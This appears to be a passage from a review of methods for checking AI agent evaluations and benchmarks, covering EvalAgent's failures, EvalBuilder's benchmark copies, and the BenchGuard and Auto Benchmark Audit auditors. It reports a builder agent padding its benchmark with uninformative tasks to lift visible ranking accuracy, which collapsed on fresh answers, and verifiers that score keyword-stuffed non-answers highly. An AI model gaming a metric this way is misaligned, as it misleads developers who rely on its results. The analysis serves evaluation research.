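Zhou and colleagues sorted all 29 of EvalAgent's failures by cause. Sonnet had 14, nine of which came from the same mistake. DeepEval runs metrics asynchronously by default so that it can work on several at once, which requires a second version of each metric's scoring function. Sonnet wrote only the ordinary version. In all nine cases, the code was otherwise sound and worked once someone turned off asynchronous mode. Fixing this mistake would raise Sonnet's Eval@1 to an estimated 87.5%.

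Four of Sonnet's other failures also involved DeepEval, such as passing it a dictionary instead of text. In the last one, the code failed to find the agent's answer in the trace and had nothing to score. Haiku's 15 failures were more varied and more basic. Six were misuses of ordinary Python functions, five came from doing arithmetic on timestamps stored as text, two were import or syntax errors, and two involved DeepEval.

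Failures also depended more on the attempt than on the agent. With Sonnet, three agents failed under both requirements and eight under only one. The hotel agent failed under the generic requirement because of a wrong data type and under the specific one because of the asynchronous mode. Zhou and colleagues suggest that generating the evaluation again would often work. Every method except B1 could run code in a shell, so a trial run before handing over the result should have exposed most of these errors.

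Only one of the 29 failures looks like an evaluation that ran but measured nothing. This was evidently a common problem with B4. Its code rarely crashed because it caught errors so broadly, but it often misread the format of the traces and scored everything zero. This is worse than a crash because a developer might think the agent had really scored zero.

### When the judge and the test run disagree

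With Sonnet as the writer, EvalAgent and B2 are nearly level on Eval@1, at 65% and 60%. Yet when Opus 4.5 compared their evaluations, EvalAgent's win-tie rate, which counts a tie as half a win, was 94.9%. (The published 37 wins, one tie and two losses give 93.8% by that formula, and with Sonnet as the judge the rate was 85%.)

B2's task was easier. It wasn't given the traces, so its code didn't have to parse them, and it generated test inputs from the source code. Some of its evaluations also got credit for running on stubs.

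But code that runs easily may not measure much. For the agent that processes medical documents, B2 generated a metric that counts words such as "diagnosis" and "medication" in the output. It would score "The diagnosis is incorrect" and "The diagnosis is Type 2 Diabetes" the same. B3, which had the traces, generated code that extracts the diagnoses and their medical codes from the agent's tool calls and checks them against correct answers. The meta-evaluator, which checks for this kind of difference, preferred EvalAgent's metrics to B2's in 37 of 40 cases. It also gave B3 a win-tie rate of 77% against B2, even though B3's code worked little more than half as often as B2's.

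The meta-evaluator has the opposite weakness, because its instructions don't include running the code. It picked EvalAgent over B2 in 37 cases, but only 26 of EvalAgent's evaluations worked on the first run. If both figures describe the same evaluations, at least 11 of the 37 it picked failed on that run.

Those 11 verdicts may still be right, because a developer can switch off the asynchronous mode in a minute, whereas a keyword count needs a new design. But someone who reads only the verdict won't know that the winner crashes. It would make more sense to run both evaluations first, send back any that fail, and ask for a comparison once both work.

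### Giving the evaluation a known answer

A stricter test is to run the evaluation on something whose score is known in advance. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, do this in AutoBenchmark, a system in which an AI agent writes benchmarks for research agents. The agent must also supply a solution to its own tasks, and the system runs that solution through the real grader before any other model attempts the tasks. If the solution scores below 0.9, the agent must repair the benchmark in at most ten attempts.

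Running a correct solution through an evaluation catches impossible tasks and graders that reject correct answers. It doesn't catch trivial tasks or graders that accept wrong answers. In one AutoBenchmark draft, the files given to the test-takers contained notes that revealed the answers. Nearly any submission scores well on such a benchmark, so a high score for a correct solution doesn't reveal the problem.

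*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tests evaluation software like any other software, by running a set of tests on the grader and planting faults in the code around it. In the benchmark it examines, calculating the score has a side effect, so a run can get the wrong label if outside software reads the score after the session has ended. An evaluation with this fault could run without an error and return different, plausible scores for different agents, so it would count as a success under Eval@1.

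### EvalBuilder: copying an expensive benchmark

Comparing an evaluation with a trusted benchmark can expose faults that don't show up when it runs without errors. Zhu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks about fixing real software issues) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) as references in EvalBuilder, their October 2026 test of cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks. A reliable substitute would be valuable because the most demanding agent benchmarks can take up to a day per task to run.

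It works as follows:

1. *Reference material.* An AI agent receives the reference scores and execution traces of seven "visible" models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.5.
2. *Construction.* It has 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a verifier, which is a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1. It can put its tasks to the visible models, see how well the resulting ranking matches the reference, and revise both tasks and verifier.
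3. *Submission.* It chooses one of its saved versions or combines tasks from several.
4. *Confirmation.* The system puts the final tasks to all ten models and grades the fresh answers with the submitted verifier. The ten include three held-out models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, whose scores and traces the agent never received.

Collecting fresh answers keeps the agent from benefiting from saved answers that it made up or hand-picked. The held-out models show whether the benchmark works for models the agent couldn't tune it to.

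The main measure is pairwise accuracy. For each pair of models with different reference scores, it asks whether the new benchmark puts the same model ahead, and a tie on the new benchmark counts as an error. Guessing would be right half the time. Spearman's correlation covers the ranking as a whole. Two further measures compare the scores themselves:

$$\text{mean error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_m |\hat{r}_m - r_m|, \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{\sigma(\hat{r})}{\sigma(r)}$$

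Here *K* is the number of models, *r_m* is model *m*'s score on the reference, *r̂_m* is its score on the new benchmark, and *σ* is the standard deviation across models. A spread of 1 means the new benchmark separates the models as much as the reference does. Zhu and colleagues also report the signed error, to show whether scores are too high or too low overall.

A small error doesn't imply a good ranking. Suppose three models score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on the reference and 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 on the copy. The mean error is only 0.07, but the copy ranks every pair in the wrong order. The copy's scores span 0.02, a tenth of the reference's 0.20, which is a warning that the copy hardly separates the models.

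### How well the copies ranked the models

| Builder | Pairwise accuracy, all | Visible pairs | Pairs with a held-out model | Spearman's ρ | Mean error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.750 | 0.467 | 0.207 | 0.641 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.622 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.297 | 0.153 | 0.877 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.489 | 0.381 | 0.583 | 0.042 | 0.277 | 0.263 |
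| GPT-5.4 | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.417 | −0.055 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.444 | 0.571 | 0.333 | −0.176 | 0.336 | 0.121 |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.619 | 0.550 | 0.682 | 0.288 | 0.079 | 0.202 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.265 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.571 | 0.550 | 0.591 | 0.190 | 0.082 | 0.985 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.429 | 0.550 | 0.318 | 0.137 | 0.030 | 0.428 |
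| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.405 | 0.700 | 0.136 | −0.193 | 0.187 | 3.906 |

Zhu and colleagues call these results promising but limited. That description is too favorable, because the builders put only 232 of 435 pairs (53%) in the right order across all ten benchmarks.

The best result, Claude Opus 4.7's 0.689 on Terminal-Bench, means 31 of 45 model pairs were ordered correctly. A random ranking of ten models does at least that well about 8% of the time, and the best of five random rankings does so about a third of the time. Opus may well have done better than chance, but one run isn't enough to establish that, and the table has only a single selected run for each builder and reference.

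DeepSeek-V4-Pro's benchmark for SWE-bench Verified is the clearest failure. It ordered 14 of 20 visible pairs correctly (0.700), but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a held-out model (0.136), where guessing would give about 11. Both figures come from fresh answers, so the drop is due to the held-out models. The benchmark also exaggerated the differences between models almost fourfold, so anyone using it on a new model would have seen large differences, mostly in the wrong direction.

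Fresh answers alone also changed the results substantially. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nine tasks on which the visible models' scores happened to agree with SWE-bench Verified. The system rejected this benchmark as too small, so the agent added 31 tasks on which, it reported, every visible model scored the same. Visible accuracy reached 0.90 and was still 0.90 for the final 50 tasks, but it fell to 0.55 with fresh answers. Opus's SWE-bench copy fell from a best of 0.80 to 0.50, while V4-Flash's Terminal-Bench copy rose from 0.286 to 0.571. Changes this large in both directions suggest that about 50 short tasks, answered once each, are too few to separate these models reliably.

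More time might not have helped much. Only V4-Flash, on Terminal-Bench, used all 16 hours, and it made no changes to the saved benchmark in the last seven hours. Stronger models than the builders are now available, and they may do better.

### Verifiers that don't check the answer

Zhu and colleagues also inspected some of the benchmarks and found that several verifiers scored answers poorly. For Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 wrote a sensible task about merging overlapping intervals, with a reference answer, but the verifier had no rule for scoring it, so every non-empty answer got 0.1. The same happened with a code-review task. Some of the rules the verifier did have were crude. For a task that involves correcting a short function, it awards points for certain words in the explanation and for the text "return i" in the code, but never runs the code. The benchmark's spread of 0.057 is unsurprising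 given these flaws.

GPT-5.4's verifier for SWE-bench Verified also relied on keywords and length. Zhu and colleagues found that it gave high scores to non-answers, each made up of the task's keywords, a function that does nothing, some words about testing, and padding. Testing with non-answers complements AutoBenchmark's check that a correct solution scores well, and it would take little effort to add to any pipeline.

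Opus's verifier for SWE-bench Verified has a subtler fault. It lowers the score of some answers that pass its tests, using penalties that a model assigned during construction, but it looks up each penalty by task and model name without checking that the answer is still the same. A visible model can therefore lose points for an answer it gave hours earlier, while the held-out models can't, because they have no stored penalties. The benchmark's accuracy was 0.682 on pairs that include held-out models and 0.500 on visible pairs. If the held-out models rank near the top of SWE-bench Verified, this error would raise the first figure. Opus is one of the three held-out models, so any preference for its own style of answer could have the same effect. All three had the same score, so the benchmark couldn't rank them against each other.

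A bad grader can therefore match the reference well, just as it can run without errors. Reading the code would have exposed most of these faults, and it is the only thing the meta-evaluator does that these two checks don't.

### Flawed and missing references

Both reference benchmarks have had defects, which a perfect copy would reproduce. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop reporting scores on that benchmark, because of faulty tests and because models had seen some of the solutions in training. The version of Terminal-Bench (2026) that Zhu and colleagues used includes repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks.

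Some defects change scores more than rankings. *Benchmarks as Software* compared 19 agents before and after the Terminal-Bench repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed (Spearman correlation of 0.958). This is a reason to trust pairwise accuracy more than mean error when the reference is imperfect. The result is less reassuring for SWE-bench Verified, where some models may have seen more of the solutions than others, which would change their ranking.

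For most agents, including the hotel agent, there is no reference, so benchmark builders often look at difficulty instead. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for scientific agents and reports that average accuracy was 22 points lower than on a human-made benchmark in computational biology and 26 points lower in materials science. Its judge also checks that each task has a well-defined answer. This check matters because, as Li and colleagues point out, a broken task, an impossible requirement or a faulty grader also lowers scores. They therefore have a language model review each benchmark for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, so without a reference the check again depends partly on a model's judgment.

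## Language models that search benchmarks for defects

A benchmark auditor examines a single benchmark and returns a list of specific defects with evidence, whereas a meta-evaluator picks the better of two pipelines. A developer can check a finding such as "the hotel agent's location metric recognises only San Francisco" in a minute, but has to study both pipelines to check a verdict that A has more relevant metrics than B. Experts can also confirm or reject the auditor's findings one by one, so a report can be useful even if half of it is wrong.

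Researchers have mostly tested auditors on published benchmarks rather than on newly generated pipelines. A published benchmark usually comes with reference answers, which an auditor can compare with the rest of the task.

### How BenchGuard works

BenchGuard, which Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in April in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, looks for contradictions between four artefacts that make up a task:

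- the instruction that the agent receives
- the reference solution, a program that the benchmark's authors believe is correct
- the evaluation script that grades the agent's output
- the configuration of the environment in which the agent works

A task's instruction, evaluation script and reference solution can each look fine on their own but conflict with one another. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that encodes a molecule's structure as a string of characters. The evaluation script searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails. In another task, the instruction names one data file and the reference solution reads a different one. Nine subject-matter experts had helped check the benchmark but missed both defects, which the benchmark's authors later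 confirmed.

BenchGuard gives the model all four artefacts in a single prompt, while ordinary code runs some fixed checks alongside. The prompt has six phases:

1. *Task.* The model works out what output the instruction asks for.
2. *Reference solution.* It traces the program line by line and compares the method, data and output format with the instruction.
3. *Evaluation logic.* It checks whether the script grades what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid answer.
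4. *Instruction.* It looks for missing information, contradictions and impossible demands. A missing column name doesn't count, because the agent can find it in the data, but an unstated statistical threshold does.
5. *Environment.* It looks for problems such as wrong file paths and missing software.
6. *Consolidation.* It merges findings that a single fix would resolve, splits those that need separate fixes, and writes the final list.

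Each finding has a location in the files, a severity, a suggested repair and one of 14 types of defect:

| Artefact at fault | Types of defect |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong method; wrong data; wrong output format |
| Evaluation script | Penalises equivalent answers; checks something the instruction didn't ask for; can't handle some valid formats; wrong numerical tolerance; expects a random process to give the same result every time |
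| Instruction | Missing information; contradiction; impossible task |
| Environment | Missing or conflicting software; wrong paths; too few resources or no network access |

If a fault could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, BenchGuard's model must attribute it to the instruction. The model also estimates the probability that each finding is real, and BenchGuard drops findings with estimates below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that nobody has calibrated these estimates.

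### Precision and recall

Studies of auditors usually measure agreement with experts by precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct findings}}{\text{all findings}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{known defects found}}{\text{all known defects}}$$

Kappa and the other chance-corrected coefficients require a fixed set of items that both raters label. A search for defects has no such set, because a task could have any number of possible defects. Precision and recall can still be calculated, because they don't depend on the number of possible defects that both the auditor and the experts rightly left out, which nobody can count.

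Kappa can measure agreement on whole tasks, since each task is either flagged or not. *Benchmarks as Software* reports a kappa of 0.80 between Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, which each sorted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by main type of defect, including "no defect". But this is agreement between two models, which may make the same mistakes.

An auditor's precision and recall both depend on who decided what counts as a defect. If researchers compare the auditor's findings with a list of known defects, the measured precision is a lower bound, because a finding that isn't on the list may still be correct. Having experts review each finding solves that problem but doesn't reveal which defects the auditor missed.

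Measuring an auditor's recall requires a list of defects compiled independently of that auditor. Tu and colleagues reported 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, which is good evidence that those 12 are real. Opus 4.6 found ten of them in the main test, four other models found seven each, and the five models together found 11. However, the list came from BenchGuard's own audits, so it omits any defect that those audits missed. If the benchmark had 40 defects, finding only those 12 would mean a recall of 30%. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the list isn't an independent test.

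Planting errors is one way to get an independent list of them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) did this with research papers and notes that the method measures recall but not precision, because a comment on an unaltered passage may be a false alarm or may identify a mistake that was already there. Measured recall may also be too high if a language model writes the planted errors, since other models may find such errors easy to spot.

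### Five models on BIXBench

BIXBench, a set of 205 bioinformatics tasks, was a better test of BenchGuard. Experts had reviewed 50 of the tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues. At least one of the five models exactly matched 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%). The best single model, Opus 4.6, matched 13 (54.2%), and three or more models agreed on only 11. Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

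The 83.3% mainly measures how well the models find vague instructions, which account for 21 of the 24 issues. One question, for example, asks for an "enrichment" analysis without specifying which of two methods to use. The other three issues concern reference answers. Because none of the 24 concerns an evaluation script, the figure provides little evidence about whether BenchGuard can find a bad grader, which is what someone checking a generated pipeline would most want to know.

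The experts' list is also not fully independent of BenchGuard, because four of BenchGuard's six authors list an affiliation with Phylo, the company that published the revisions. Tu and colleagues state, however, that the experts worked independently of BenchGuard.

High recall came with many unmatched findings. The models reported 383 findings in total, including repeats. The published percentages imply that 51 matched a known issue exactly and another 60 matched one partially, with the model identifying the right area but not the exact problem. Precision against the experts' list was therefore 13%, or 29% with partial matches. The paper reports higher exact-match precision, 23% to 47% for individual models, because it excludes 220 findings on the 33 tasks that the experts hadn't revised.

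Tu and colleagues then sorted the 272 unmatched findings. They judged that 24 were probably real contradictions, covering five distinct problems because several models had found the same ones. In one, the evaluation code removes a minus sign before comparing answers. In another, the reference solution drops two samples, and the agent is not told. All five models caught the dropped samples, which the experts had missed, so these five correct findings count as false alarms when compared with the experts' list.

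Another 44 findings were reasonable suggestions that didn't affect scores. The remaining 204 were complaints with no demonstrated effect on scores, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent would already have. Between 20% and 47% of all findings had some merit, depending on how much credit partial matches and minor suggestions deserve. That would be poor for an automatic filter but is acceptable for a list that a person will check. Sorting the findings took less than an hour.

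### A language model as the matcher

The recall figure for BIXBench also depends on an LLM judge. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five auditors, decided whether a finding and a known issue described the same problem. It was instructed to match generously, choosing "partial" over "unrelated" when in doubt.

Tu and colleagues repeated the matching with other models. Exact matches fell from 20 of 24 to 19 with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so recall ranged from 71% to 83% depending on the matcher. The number of issues with at least a partial match stayed at 23 or 24. The researchers also checked every exact match behind the 83.3% by hand and found no errors. That figure is therefore reasonably solid, although a stricter reader might call some of those matches partial.

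### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a system of two agents that searches for evidence instead of receiving it all in one prompt. The collector downloads a benchmark's code and data, then writes and runs a script that creates a standard record for each task. The record contains the instruction, the reference answer, paths to the tests and other files, and notes on how the grading works. The auditor opens those files with the tools in Claude Code and looks for faults in the instruction, environment or evaluation.

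The auditor has to imagine five competent developers who see the prompt but not the tests. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the task has a defect, unless it is clear and simply hard. The defect is minor if a developer could work out what the tests require with some effort, and major if even an expert could not.

In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's definition. In trajectory mode, it also reads execution traces and test results from agents that have attempted the task. On eight benchmarks audited both ways, the share of tasks flagged with major issues was on average 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode. About 53% of the major issues found in trajectory mode were also rated major in static mode. Wang and colleagues regard this overlap as support for static mode, but static mode still missed or downgraded nearly half of the major issues found in trajectory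 mode.

Traces don't always help. BenchGuard with Opus 4.6 found 11 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects when it could see an agent's program, up from 10 when it couldn't. On BIXBench, its exact matches fell from 13 to 8 when it was given traces, which were only summaries of agents' runs.

Auto Benchmark Audit costs about $0.60 per task with Opus 4.7, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. BenchGuard's single prompt cost $0.12 per task with Opus 4.6. When both systems used Opus 4.6, Auto Benchmark Audit exactly matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and BenchGuard matched 13. Both found 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects. Two extra issues on one benchmark are weak evidence that opening files improves an audit.

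### Defects in 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. AI companies cite some of these benchmarks when they release models, and the rest came from the benchmark track of the NeurIPS 2025 conference.

| Domain | Tasks | Major issue | Only minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
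| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Multimodal | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| **All** | **34,285** | **25.7%** | **15.1%** |

In safety and alignment, about half of the issues concerned the evaluation, such as unreliable LLM judges or tests that covered too little. This is plausible, because it is harder to grade whether a reply is harmful than whether a number is correct. Three entries considerably raise the share of tasks flagged in this category. The auditor flagged 197 of 200 tasks in BenchmarkCards, 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench and 26 of 27 in BenchRisk. Without them, the share would be about 36%. Such high rates in the three entries may come from one fault that affects every task,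 or from an auditor that misunderstood the material. BenchmarkCards, for instance, documents other benchmarks and is not a test with answers.

### How often the findings were right

Wang and colleagues compared some of the findings with repairs by Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers and had people review others.

| Findings checked | Mode | Strict precision | With partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 on repaired Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, against the list of repairs | Trajectory | 58.3% | 70.8% |
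| 11 on seven other Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, by human review | Trajectory | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| 56 major issues from 12 benchmarks, by human review | Static | 73% | 91% |
| 30 minor issues from the same benchmarks, by human review | Static | 63% | 83% |
| 25 major issues from SWE-bench Verified, by human review | Trajectory | 92% | 96% |

At the time of the comparison, Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had proposed repairs to 22 of its 89 tasks. Wang and colleagues excluded four tasks where the repair only adjusted resources or the reference solution, and extracted 21 issues from the rest. Auto Benchmark Audit found 14 of the 21 issues (66.7% recall), or 17 (81.0%) counting partial matches.

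*Benchmarks as Software* reports that the maintainers used language-model auditors to find defects and draft repairs, which people then reviewed. The fixes were therefore not independent of language models, although Auto Benchmark Audit describes them as entirely independent of its own findings. The models that *Benchmarks as Software* tested as auditors include Opus 4.6, which Auto Benchmark Audit used for this comparison. Defects that Opus tends to miss may also be missing from the reference list, which would make recall look better than it is.

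The 58.3% precision counts only findings on tasks that the maintainers had repaired. Auto Benchmark Audit also flagged 11 other tasks, with at least 15 findings in total, and including these would reduce strict precision against the list to 36% or less. But some of these extra findings were right. The maintainers' final release repaired 28 tasks, and the auditor had already flagged one of the six additions for an environment problem. The human reviewers also agreed fully with eight of the 11 findings on seven other flagged tasks.

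The maintainers did not fix those seven tasks in the final release. They either overlooked the problems or thought the tasks were acceptable, so the precision of these findings depends on who judges them.

In the larger human review, the reviewer agreed with the auditor that one question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, had a major defect. The question shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* from the convent of San Marco in Florence and asks what kind of place it was made for, but the official answer was "royal palace". Another task told the agent to prefer official sources, but for one entry the grader accepted only someone's personal copy of a code repository. The auditor reported this as a major defect too. The reviewer disagreed, although the complaint looks reasonable.

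The 92% precision on SWE-bench Verified is encouraging but comes from only 25 findings, and its 95% interval runs from about 75% to 98%. The auditor also flagged both tasks that OpenAI cited as examples of unreliable grading when it stopped using the benchmark. High precision is easier to achieve on a benchmark known to have many bad tests, so the figure may not hold for a cleaner one.

In the most useful design, people check a random set of tasks, whether or not the auditor flagged them. *Benchmarks as Software* ran its auditor on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, which draws on 29 benchmarks, and Harbor-Index's developers then reviewed all 34. They confirmed 12 of the 14 flagged tasks, a precision of 86%. They also found three defects the auditor had missed: a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results, and a question with two plausible answers. If those were in three separate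 tasks, recall was about 80%, though the sample is small.

### What the 25.7% figure means

Multiplying the 25.7% by the reviewed precision gives a rough estimate of how many tasks have a confirmed major issue:

$$0.257 \times 0.73 \approx 0.19, \qquad 0.257 \times 0.91 \approx 0.23$$

An estimated 19% of tasks have a major issue under the strict standard, or 23% if partial agreement counts. The 95% interval for the strict precision is about 60% to 83%, which would put the 19% estimate between 15% and 21%.

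These estimates assume that the 12 reviewed benchmarks are typical of all 168, which they probably aren't. Developers use these prominent benchmarks to compare leading models, and none is about safety or medicine, the two domains with the highest rates. No one has measured the precision of the safety findings, so there is no sound way to correct the 42.2%. If the auditor misunderstood collections such as BenchmarkCards, the precision of the safety findings could be much lower than 73%.

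The 73% precision is per finding, not per task like the 25.7% figure. Flagged tasks have 1.6 major findings on average, and a task is defective if even one of them is correct, so the share of flagged tasks with a real defect may be higher than 73%.

Missed defects also make the estimate too low. If precision and recall were the same everywhere, the true rate would be

$$\text{defective share} = \text{flagged share} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} \approx 0.257 \times \frac{0.73}{0.667} \approx 0.28$$

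This is only an illustration, since the recall comes from one benchmark in trajectory mode and the 25.7% comes from static audits. But other evidence also suggests that static mode misses many defects or rates them as minor. On Terminal-Bench 2, it found major issues in five of 89 tasks (6%) and only minor issues in another 19, while the maintainers repaired 28 (31%). On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, it found major issues in 12% and only minor issues in another 19%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, based on a review by supervised agents and human annotators. On both benchmarks, the combined rate of major and minor issues is much closer to the share of tasks repaired or estimated to be broken than the major rate alone is.

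Errors that require deep subject knowledge to recognize are probably the hardest to find. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) had language models look for errors in mathematical problems written in the proof language Lean. The models found most of the errors but also raised many false alarms. They did better when a definition plainly didn't match the problem than when they had to judge whether the formal version preserved the mathematical meaning.

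Difficult mathematics benchmarks can contain many errors, even though mathematics had the lowest rate of major issues in the audit by Wang and colleagues. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. FrontierMath was not among the 168 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited.

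Comparing models' answers with the official ones may be enough to find many mistakes in multiple-choice benchmarks. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), two researchers ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a long-established test of general knowledge. The official answer was wrong for 63 of the 69 disputed questions, a precision of 91%. However, the method can't find errors that the models share with the answer key.

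### Removing tasks and repairing them

Wang and colleagues also found that removing the tasks flagged in trajectory mode raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The increase is weak evidence that the tasks were defective, because removing hard but sound tasks would also raise scores.

Repairing tasks and running the agents again is a better test. In *Benchmarks as Software*, pass rates on five Terminal-Bench tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50% after repairs, mostly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. The pass rate on another task fell from 53% to 37%, because a broken environment had given agents credit for wrong answers. Repairs to ScienceAgentBench after BenchGuard's audit changed five published results by only −1.9 to +2.0 percentage points, so even real defects may hardly change a benchmark's overall scores.
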